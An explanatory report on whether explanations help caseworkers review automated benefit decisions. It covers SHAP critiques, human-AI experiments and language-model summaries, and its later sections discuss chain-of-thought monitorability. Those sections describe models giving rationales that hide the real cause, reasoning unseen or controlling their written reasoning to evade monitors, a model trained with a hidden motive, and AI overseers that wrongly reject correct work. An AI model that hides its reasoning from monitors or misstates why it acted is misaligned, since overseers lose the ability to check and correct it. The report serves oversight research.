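LIME explains a case by making slightly altered copies of it, running the model on them and fitting a simpler model to the results. Other methods can rank the inputs of the same case differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines how two models can make the same predictions but produce different attributions. An office that replaced its model could therefore start giving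 claimants different reasons for the same decisions.

*XALIGN* (2026) presents disagreement between explanation methods as a source of insight into the model. That may be true for the staff who maintain the model. They can follow Sarpong and Commey's advice to check first whether the methods use the same output and comparison group, and whether each has used enough samples. A benefits reviewer with eight minutes can't make these checks. It seems better for the office to test several methods in advance and show the reviewer one, since a reviewer who saw three could choose whichever agreed with his own view.

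Correlated inputs can also mislead reviewers. Petrie's income looks high because the records contain a second job that she no longer has, so her bars for "two employers" and "income" come from the same error. Her reviewer may count them as two independent reasons. Sibyl had a similar problem. Its model used both a child's age and a set of age groups, and an age group could have a large contribution while the age itself had none. The designers merged these factors and added up their contributions.

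Correlation also makes the missing inputs harder to fill in. If the tool draws them from other claimants at random, it creates people who can't exist, such as a claimant with one employer and wages from two. The model wasn't trained on such people, so its scores for them mean little. If the tool uses only realistic combinations, it may credit an input that the model doesn't use, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. According to *GRANITE* (2026), dependence between inputs can make explanations disagree even when the inputs have no combined effect like the 30 points in the fraud example.

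For medical scans, the explanation is often a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the output. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark of chest X-rays on which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists. A heatmap that marks the wrong area could still be faithful if the model itself relied on that area. One basic test of faithfulness is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. Some well-known methods fail this test because their heatmaps hardly change, which means the heatmaps did not reflect what the model had learned.

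Explanations can also mislead by design, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that people can manipulate black box models to give plausible but misleading ones.

### The formal case against SHAP scores

A more basic objection is that SHAP scores can mislead even when calculated exactly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) demonstrate this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* with a model that has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. If A is 1, the output is 1, whatever B is. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1.

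Take the case in which both inputs are 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 as long as A does, so B is irrelevant here. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 when the model knows only A, and 1.25 when it knows only B. The SHAP scores are:

- A: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
- B: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The explanation gives a score of 0 to the input that determines the output and all the credit to the irrelevant input. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples for models with smooth outputs.

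The replacement keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S). Now v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S at their present values guarantees the same output, and 0 otherwise. Input A then gets a score of 1 and input B gets 0. In the fraud example, the bank investigates the customer only if she has both a late payment and a new address, so each gets a score of ½. The comparison group no longer affects the scores, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible customer.

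Nobody can check every possible customer for a complex model, so the researchers' software, nuSHAP, checks a sample. Sampling brings back some of the earlier problem. If everyone in the sample has a new address, the late payment guarantees an investigation within that sample, so nuSHAP attributes the result entirely to the late payment.

The researchers compared the five inputs that SHAP and nuSHAP ranked highest on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods, which fits the result for the digits but not the one for the flowers. On the tabular datasets, nuSHAP took about 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per case on average, which is fine for a benefits office but too slow for a system that must respond in milliseconds.

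Low overlap shows that the two definitions differ, but not which one is more useful to a reviewer. One objection to the critique is that SHAP and the logical test may measure different kinds of importance. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people justified using Shapley values by saying that an input without influence gets 0, and that they don't see how scores without this property could avoid misleading people. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) advises against using the existing definition because it is unclear when that definition misleads.

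The critique is right that a SHAP score of 0 doesn't prove an input irrelevant. But the researchers built their small examples to show that SHAP can reverse the importance of inputs, so it is less clear how often this happens in deployed models. The replacement ignores how much an input changes the score if the recommendation stays the same. If correcting an error lowered Petrie's score from 0.82 to 0.71, the recommendation would still be to stop her payment, so the replacement would give the correction no importance. A reviewer might want to know how close the correction brought her to the threshold.

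### What dashboards show in aggregate

Staff who monitor the whole system need to see patterns across cases, such as drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes a model less reliable over time. A dashboard can plot the distribution of scores, the values of each input and the average attribution of each input from month to month. When the payroll change put phantom second jobs into 500 of the larger office's 10,000 claims, the share of claims with two employers would have jumped by five percentage points, and staff could have seen this before anyone knew which claims were wrong. They would still have had to open some files to rule out a real rise in second jobs, which would cause the same jump.

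*XALIGN* mentions tools that let staff investigate further. Google's What-If Tool lets users divide cases into groups and see how changed inputs would affect the output, and Manifold compares the predictions of different models.

Dashboards can also compare error rates between groups, but someone has to choose which rate to compare. Suppose Petrie's 1,000 claims come from two districts:

| | North | South |
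|---|---|---|
| Eligible claimants | 450 | 450 |
| Ineligible claimants | 75 | 25 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 20 |
| Share of eligible claimants flagged | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 50% |

Eligible claimants are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either district, so a dashboard comparing this rate shows no problem. But a flag in the south is twice as likely to be wrong, so a reviewer who accepts flags at the same rate in both districts would mistakenly stop a larger share of payments there. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Report*, which describes the state's child-welfare screening model, calls it "critical to pick a concrete definition of fairness" before measuring bias.

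Reviewers can estimate the share of flags that are wrong by checking only flagged claims, but to estimate the share of eligible claimants who are flagged, they also need to check a random sample of unflagged claims.

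## Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

An explanation can accurately describe what drove a score without helping the reviewer spot a wrong score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with their fraud-review screen at Feedzai. The 37 participants completed 3,735 case reviews using data on card fraud, credit, income and health in pregnancy. For each case, they saw either no explanation or a bar chart from one of the eight Shapley variants, on an otherwise identical screen.

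The results below are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. A ratio of 1 for clarity is the average across all explanations.

| How the variant fills in missing inputs | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Explanation rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
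| Values from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each input drawn independently | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual values | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with certain scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

If participants got 80 percent of cases right without an explanation, the estimates in the accuracy column would mean they got between 75 and 83 percent right with one, depending on the variant. No variant made a statistically significant difference, but the estimates are imprecise. For the best variant, the margin of error runs from about 77 to 87 percent, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

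Confidence rose most clearly with three variants: averages, similar cases and counterfactual values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias in this. They measured accuracy and confidence but not how often people accepted a wrong score, so their results are more direct evidence of overconfidence than of automation bias. Still, participants were much less likely to decide correctly when the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19), which suggests that many followed the score. The five professional fraud analysts were no more accurate than the other participants.

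### Quality scores that did not predict usefulness

Developers often evaluate explanations without asking anyone to use them. One common test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain, which should happen fast if the ranking is faithful. Other tests check whether an explanation stays stable when the inputs change slightly, whether it changes when a case crosses the decision threshold, and whether it concentrates on a few inputs.

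Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such scores predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. None of the standard measures was positively associated with either. The variant that used zeros did best on the removal test, but participants rated it the least clear. They were also confused by the variant that concentrated on the fewest inputs, which was based on cases with certain scores. These tests can help engineers find faults in an explanation method, but a buyer can't use them to predict how reviewers will respond to it.

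### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw 5 scenarios without a recommendation and 12 with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1).

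Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. A third group came with four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, and a fourth came with experts' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. On their own, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

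| Explanation | Score when the recommendation was right | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered scores from 0.357, and the drop was statistically significant when the recommendations came with facts from the history. The four kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore shows that listing facts did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but it does not show that listing them was worse than giving no explanation.

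The clinicians also gained little from good advice. They would have scored 0.667 by accepting every recommendation, right or wrong, but with recommendations they averaged 0.356, about the same as without. Unlike in the Feedzai study, explanations did not change their confidence.

### When agreement looks like improvement

In many earlier experiments, explanations raised people's accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people using it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they understood nothing new.

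The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer did not improve on this, with accuracy at 88 percent.

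That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on the book reviews and learned to rely on it less.

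### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers in harder mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

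Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort involved when they choose whether to accept the output, redo the task, or check the explanation. Accepting the output takes no effort. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as the task itself, so people had little reason to do it. For example, to check a list of ingredients and their calories, someone has to estimate the calories again.

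The saving is easy to calculate. Let t be the time it takes to redo a case, k the time it takes to check the explanation, and q the share of outputs that are wrong. If the reviewer checks every case and redoes only those that fail, he needs k + q·t per case instead of t. Checking therefore saves time when

k < (1 − q)·t

In Joan Petrie's benefits office, a full review takes eight minutes and a third of the flags are wrong, so a check saves time only if it takes less than 5 minutes 20 seconds. This assumes that the check catches every wrong flag and passes every right one. It also leaves out that the reviewer is tempted to accept flags without checking, because he saves the time and Petrie bears the loss if he is wrong.

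*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. When people can verify it, even inaccurate software is useful. If someone solves 80 percent of problems alone and can always tell whether the software's answer is right, software that is right only 10 percent of the time would raise that person's accuracy to 82 percent, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

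Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five where it did, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but it isn't an independent test of Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer, because they proposed the theory to explain results that were already known.

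### A cited letter and a bar chart

Suppose the software recommends stopping a claimant's housing benefit because his tenancy ended on 31 March, and links to a letter from his landlord. The reviewer opens the letter and sees that it does not support the stated reason, because only the lease on a parking space has ended. This check takes one minute, while working through the whole file takes eight. If a third of such recommendations are wrong and the reviewer works through the whole file only for those, each case takes 3 minutes 40 seconds on average.

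Even if the letter confirmed that the tenancy had ended, the claimant could have moved to another flat and still qualified. A link to a source is therefore more useful for exposing a false reason than for proving that a decision is right.

Petrie's bar chart shows "two employers +0.48, income +0.25, rent −0.03". A claimant who did have two jobs could have the same chart. If a third of the flags with this chart are wrong, the reviewer who studies it still has a one-in-three chance of looking at a wrong flag. A more faithful chart would not help, because the model did rely on the two employers. The reviewer can use the chart to decide to check the employment records, but he needs a payslip or a leaving date to establish whether the claimant had two jobs.

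Sometimes a chart or heatmap exposes a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. But such obvious faults are rare, and the diagnosis may be right even if the reason is wrong. The doctor then has to read the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

The reviewer needed to see the evidence against the recommendation. A link to the source would not have helped Petrie either if it led only to her employers' filings, which do show two sets of wages for April and May.

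### Evidence without a verdict

A tool can show reviewers evidence and leave out the conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, using the 280 sentences their AI was least confident about. They compared nine forms of assistance with unaided work.

Showing people only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The benefit of quotations fits well with the view that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, since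 finding the quotations takes most of the effort and reading them takes little.

As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences. The account based on checking effort can explain this, because help is worth less once people can do the task easily themselves. It doesn't explain why the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made the raters less accurate than they were without help.

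### Evidence for and against each option

A related design presents arguments for and against several options and recommends none of them. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a mock social network. Each participant picked the section of German criminal law that a post violated. One group saw a single highlighted suggestion with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against the candidate sections, with none highlighted. A third group worked without AI.

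Each participant with AI help saw one post that the AI got right and one that it got wrong. In the second design, the AI counted as wrong if the incorrect section had the stronger supporting arguments.

| | Single suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

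The difference when the AI was right could be chance, while the 28-point gain when it was wrong was highly significant. The size of the gain depended on the type of error:

- In a near miss, the AI favoured a closely related section, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. The odds of a correct answer were about 11 times higher with arguments for and against.
- An overbroad error pointed to a related but wider offence, such as religious defamation. Here the odds were about four times higher.
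- An out-of-scope error pointed to an irrelevant law, such as one on private images. The statistical model implies no advantage here. People with a single suggestion already caught these errors more often than near misses.

Petrie's phantom second job is most like a near miss, because it looks plausible. A screen for her case could list the wages from two employers as a reason to stop the payment. It could also show the points against stopping it: her new job began in March, some employers file late, and the file has no payslip from the old job for April. Those points would not prove she still qualifies, but they would give the reviewer a reason to ask her for the payslip.

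This result does not fit a simple version of the checking-cost account, because people caught more errors with a design that took longer to use. This may be because they had no highlighted answer to accept, so they couldn't skip the check as easily. Sekwenz and colleagues added the arguments and removed the suggestion at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

They also tested accuracy only against the single suggestion, not against unaided work. Jain and colleagues compared a similar design with unaided work. Their AI argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate, and raters did about as well as without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. The two experiments suggest that arguments on both sides reduce the harm a wrong recommendation does, but not that they improve on a person working alone.

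Participants also had to justify their reports in writing, as legal reviewers do, and with this design their reasons were no better than those of people without AI. When the AI's error was overbroad, 92 percent of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removing the post, compared with 82 percent of those who saw a single suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but seeing both sides did not appear to make participants more restrained.

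### Learning from outcomes

An explanation that can't settle a single case might still help over many cases if reviewers learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. To learn this, they need to find out the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 earlier studies, only ten of which included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

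They compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI working alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, but there may be no benefit (95 percent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so those that gave feedback may differ from the others in ways that matter more. Bansal and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution because participants who saw only the AI's confidence did just as well as those who also saw explanations, even though both groups learned the right answer after every question. Both groups did better than either people or the AI alone.

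Feedback is also harder to arrange at work, where many errors are discovered late or never, so benefits staff would have to learn from explanations mainly by practising on old claims.

### What to require before buying

Evidence that a vendor's explanations are faithful, stable and concise, or that users trust them, doesn't show that an office's reviewers will approve fewer wrong outputs. The office should ask for a trial with its own staff on old claims with known outcomes. Some reviewers should see the score and the explanation, and others the same screen without the explanation. If the office compares the tool with having no software at all, it may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the score.

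The trial should count wrong approvals and wrong overrides separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, which can hide both kinds of error. If 95 percent of outputs are right, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is 95 percent accurate. Petrie's reviewer approves 10 of 40 wrong flags and overturns 8 of 80 right ones, so a new tool has to improve on both figures.

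The wrong outputs in the trial should include plausible ones, such as nonexistent second jobs, because reviewers may catch absurd errors without help. The trial should include enough wrong outputs to detect a difference, since even with 3,735 reviews, the Feedzai study could not distinguish a small loss from a useful gain. The office should also record the time per case and how confident reviewers are when they are wrong. A confident reviewer has less reason to ask for a payslip, so the office should not buy the tool if it makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

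Some requirements can go into the contract. Each stated reason should link to the record that supports it, and the screen should also show records that support the opposite conclusion. The office should be able to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. It should also be free to repeat the trial after a few months, because Jain and colleagues found that help which works for beginners can become useless or harmful once they have had practice.

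## What can a reviewer learn from text that a language model writes?

Until now, Joan Petrie's reviewer has worked with a score and perhaps a bar chart. The office could also use a language model to summarise the file, draft the decision letter or write a reason for the recommendation. A language model is software that generates text in reply to instructions.

A reviewer who has a clear summary of a claimant's wages and rent may see no need to read the file. He can't learn about either from a score of 0.82, so he has to open the documents. A draft letter can narrow his job further, because someone who is correcting the wording of a refusal may not ask whether the office should refuse at all. Text is also harder to calibrate than scores, because the office can compare scores with how past claims turned out but has no similar test for a paragraph about one claimant.

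### A misleading summary with no false sentences

Suppose the office is looking into the savings of Tomas Novak, a warehouse worker. His file contains 14 documents, and the language model produces this summary:

> On 3 April, Mr Novak's bank account received 9,400 euros. The savings limit for this benefit is 8,000 euros. Mr Novak did not declare the payment on his April form. The office wrote to him about it on 4 May and 18 May. The file contains no written reply.

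Every sentence is true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that Novak hid his savings and ignored two letters. The money was an insurance payment after his mother's death. The next page of the bank statement shows that he paid an undertaker 9,150 euros on 6 April. The limit applies to savings on the last day of the month, when he had 640 euros, so he had nothing to declare and is still eligible. On 20 May he phoned the office and explained this, and a clerk typed a note of the call.

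The reviewer could check the summary against the bank statement, the form and the two letters in a couple of minutes and find no mistakes. He would have to read the other ten documents to find out what is missing, and the summary was meant to save him that work.

Fluent writing can make people less likely to check it. Jain and colleagues cite disinformation research in which written explanations could make non-experts more accurate, but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. They also cite evidence that people may judge an output's reliability better when it expresses uncertainty in words instead of numbers. A sentence such as "It is unclear whether Mr Novak still has the money" might have prompted the reviewer to check the next page of the bank statement.

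### Is the stated reason the real one?

If a colleague had written the summary, the reviewer could ask her why she left out the phone call. Her answer might be incomplete, but it would probably relate to what she did. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but they may not reflect how it produced the text.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and generated plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. In the same way, a model could give "undeclared savings above the limit" as its reason for stopping Novak's payment when his foreign surname had been the deciding factor.

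Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text when producing the answer, so it can be more informative than a reason written afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint position paper, recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

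The text's usefulness also depends on the reviewer's question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes between asking what steps a model took and why it gave a particular answer. A chain of thought could correctly record that the model compared 9,400 euros with the limit of 8,000 but omit the influence of Novak's surname, which could hide discrimination in an adverse decision.

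In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, and the other is controlling what the written reasoning shows. Models that learned to predict text more accurately during initial training were better at unwritten reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Later training, through reinforcement learning or on model-generated text, could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

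Neither ability proves that a particular rationale is false, and Wang and colleagues call them imperfect proxies. A model that can decide Novak's case without writing anything may still accurately explain what drove the result. But the reviewer has less reason to assume the explanation is accurate, because the answer doesn't depend on the text.

Earlier evidence was more reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning. The November findings suggest that this may not last. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)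 finds that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. The training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it also helped with models without this problem. However, a text can be informative about an output without giving its true cause. Anyone who reads "undeclared savings above the limit" can predict that the model will recommend stopping the payment, whether or not the savings caused the recommendation.

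### Testing a rationale without seeing inside the model

A reviewer may not have access to the model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning, not the original text. Anthropic offered several settings, and for some of its models the default was to leave the reasoning out. Novak's reviewer could therefore be reading machine-written summaries of both his file and the model's reasoning about it, and either summary could omit something important.

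*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring software that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The software's vendor may struggle to get technical information from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer who buys the software to oversee the system.

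Oversight staff can still test a rationale by changing the input. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so they run each version of a file many times. Suppose the model recommends stopping Novak's payment in 45 of 50 runs, but in only 30 of 50 when they replace his surname with a common local one. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the surname affected the recommendation even if no rationale mentioned it. The test requires no access beyond permission to submit cases, but it finds only influences that someone has thought to look for. A reviewer with eight minutes per case can't run it, but he can treat the rationale as a set of statements to check against the file rather than as a record of how the model reached its result.

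### Links to the source passage

The simplest aid is a link from each statement to the passage that supports it. Ordinary software can rule out invented quotations by checking that each one appears word for word in the document. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues tested at Google DeepMind guaranteed word-for-word quotations, but the researchers warned raters that a genuine quotation could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

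In their experiments, selected quotations helped inexperienced raters, but a list of search results alone did not, so the benefit seems to have come from the selection. However, selection also left Novak's phone call out of the summary. The summary would be just as misleading if all five sentences about him had working links.

The researchers also gave the quotations to people deciding the 280 sentences that the AI deferred. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 percent of them, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3 percent without assistance to 91.3 percent. This is one of the few realistic tests in which people improved on an AI system that was more accurate than they were. But the quotations may not account for the whole two-point gain, because the assisted ratings came from a later round, when some raters were already practised. In a further round with practised raters, overall accuracy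 without assistance was 90.3 percent.

For a case file, the screen could also list every document the summary does not link to. Novak's list would have ten entries, including "undertaker's invoice" and "note of telephone call, 20 May", and a reviewer who saw the telephone note listed would probably open it. Such a list takes almost no effort to produce, but it would be less useful for a file of 200 documents. It would also omit the bank statement, which shows the payment to the undertaker, because the summary links to another page of that document.

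### Splitting the judgement into parts

The software could split the question of whether Novak's payment should stop into smaller questions that a reviewer can answer from the file. The Google DeepMind assistant similarly split each sentence into separate factual claims, searched for evidence on each one, selected quotations, and then rated the claims and the sentence as a whole.

For a benefits decision, the questions should come from the eligibility rules and not from the summary. Splitting the summary would give the reviewer five true statements to confirm. The rules would lead to more useful questions:

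- How much did the claimant have in savings on the last day of the month?
- Has he replied to the office in any form, including by phone?

The reviewer can't answer the first question from the summary, so they have to look for the closing balance. The second question leads them to the clerk's note.

Jain and colleagues cite a review which found that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone when the AI completes parts of a task instead of the whole. The assistant's reasoning and verdicts misled raters when it was wrong, so the office could let the model find the relevant pages and leave the answers blank for the reviewer to fill in. This won't help if the rules call for a judgement that is hard to split into parts, such as whether stopping the payment would cause exceptional hardship.

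### A second model that criticises the first

A critique model looks for faults in another model's output. If it had Novak's complete file and were told to list all the evidence against stopping his payment, it might well find the phone note and the undertaker's invoice. It could not find either if it had only the summary.

The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Its developers also found that a critic that reports more real problems tends to report more imaginary ones. Each false criticism takes up the reviewer's time, and after a few of them the reviewer may start to ignore the critic.

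In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of earlier research, this helps only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. A benefits office may meet that condition, because both models can process all 14 documents while the reviewer has read only a few. He would still need to open the phone note himself, because a model could describe it wrongly.

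### When a model decides whether another model's work passes

An office with too few reviewers might let the second model accept or reject drafts, so that people see only the rejected ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such AI overseers react to a procedural trace, a written account of the steps that the first model supposedly took. The study tested only models, so it can't show how human reviewers would react to the same accounts.

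Five AI overseers checked a model's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks, producing 4,551 usable judgements. Each restaurant had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service, and the recommendation was either correct or violated one of them. The overseers also saw customer reviews, including one that exposed any violation. The researchers varied whether a label showed which restaurant each review described, and how detailed the account of the recommendation was. The most elaborate account included the claim that the model had re-examined the criterion in question, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

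The overseers caught at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, so the false assurances did not fool them. But three of the five rejected many more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed:

| Overseer | Correct work rejected, reviews unlabelled: no account → most elaborate | Correct work rejected, reviews labelled: no account → most elaborate |
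|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear rise |

Without labels, about 60 percent of the reasons given for these wrong rejections were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. The labels eliminated that reason, but the three models still rejected more correct work when the account was more detailed. In about half of the remaining cases, they treated a criterion as failed because no review confirmed it. Qwen3-next-80b was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so an office could not use its confidence to filter out the mistakes.

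Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of this on 1,000 items when half are wrong. With unlabelled reviews, adding a detailed account prevents 7 missed errors and causes 105 more wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If only a third of the items are wrong, as in Petrie's office, a detailed account would, at the same rates, prevent about 5 missed errors and cause 140 more wrong rejections, a ratio of about 30 to 1. At eight minutes each, human reviewers would spend nearly 19 extra hours on those 140 cases.

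An office can reduce the problem by labelling each piece of evidence with the person and period it concerns, and by removing the first model's account before the second model checks the work. It should also measure how much correct work the overseer rejects. The near-perfect detection rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the review that exposed the mistake was always on the screen. An overseer that saw only Novak's summary would not have had that evidence. The tasks all came from one subject. The two models that held steady were both made by Anthropic, so it is unclear what made them more robust.

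### Turning a model's internal activity into words

Another approach bypasses the written reasoning and examines activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes between reading a text and producing its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating these into sentences. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy processes a text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
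2. The second copy turns that activation into a written description.
3. The third copy tries to reconstruct the original activation from the description alone.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, since an accurate reconstruction suggests that the description contains the right information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. *LatentQA* presents a related method in which a model learns to answer open-ended questions about activations.

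Anthropic tested its method on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which led to odd behaviour such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI investigators using the method identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent when they had only other tools. The method clearly helped, but the investigators still failed at least 85 percent of the time.

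The descriptions can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had processed. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't so easily check a statement about the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, which makes it impractical for every part of a long document.

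By December 2026, Anthropic was using monitors based on this kind of translation with deployed models. Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to activations, which a benefits office usually lacks if it rents a model over the internet. Anthropic has released versions for several open models, so an office that runs one of those could try the method when auditing its system. It would be unwise to show caseworkers the descriptions, which would be another fluent text they could not check against the file.

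## How are limits and rules built into the workflow?

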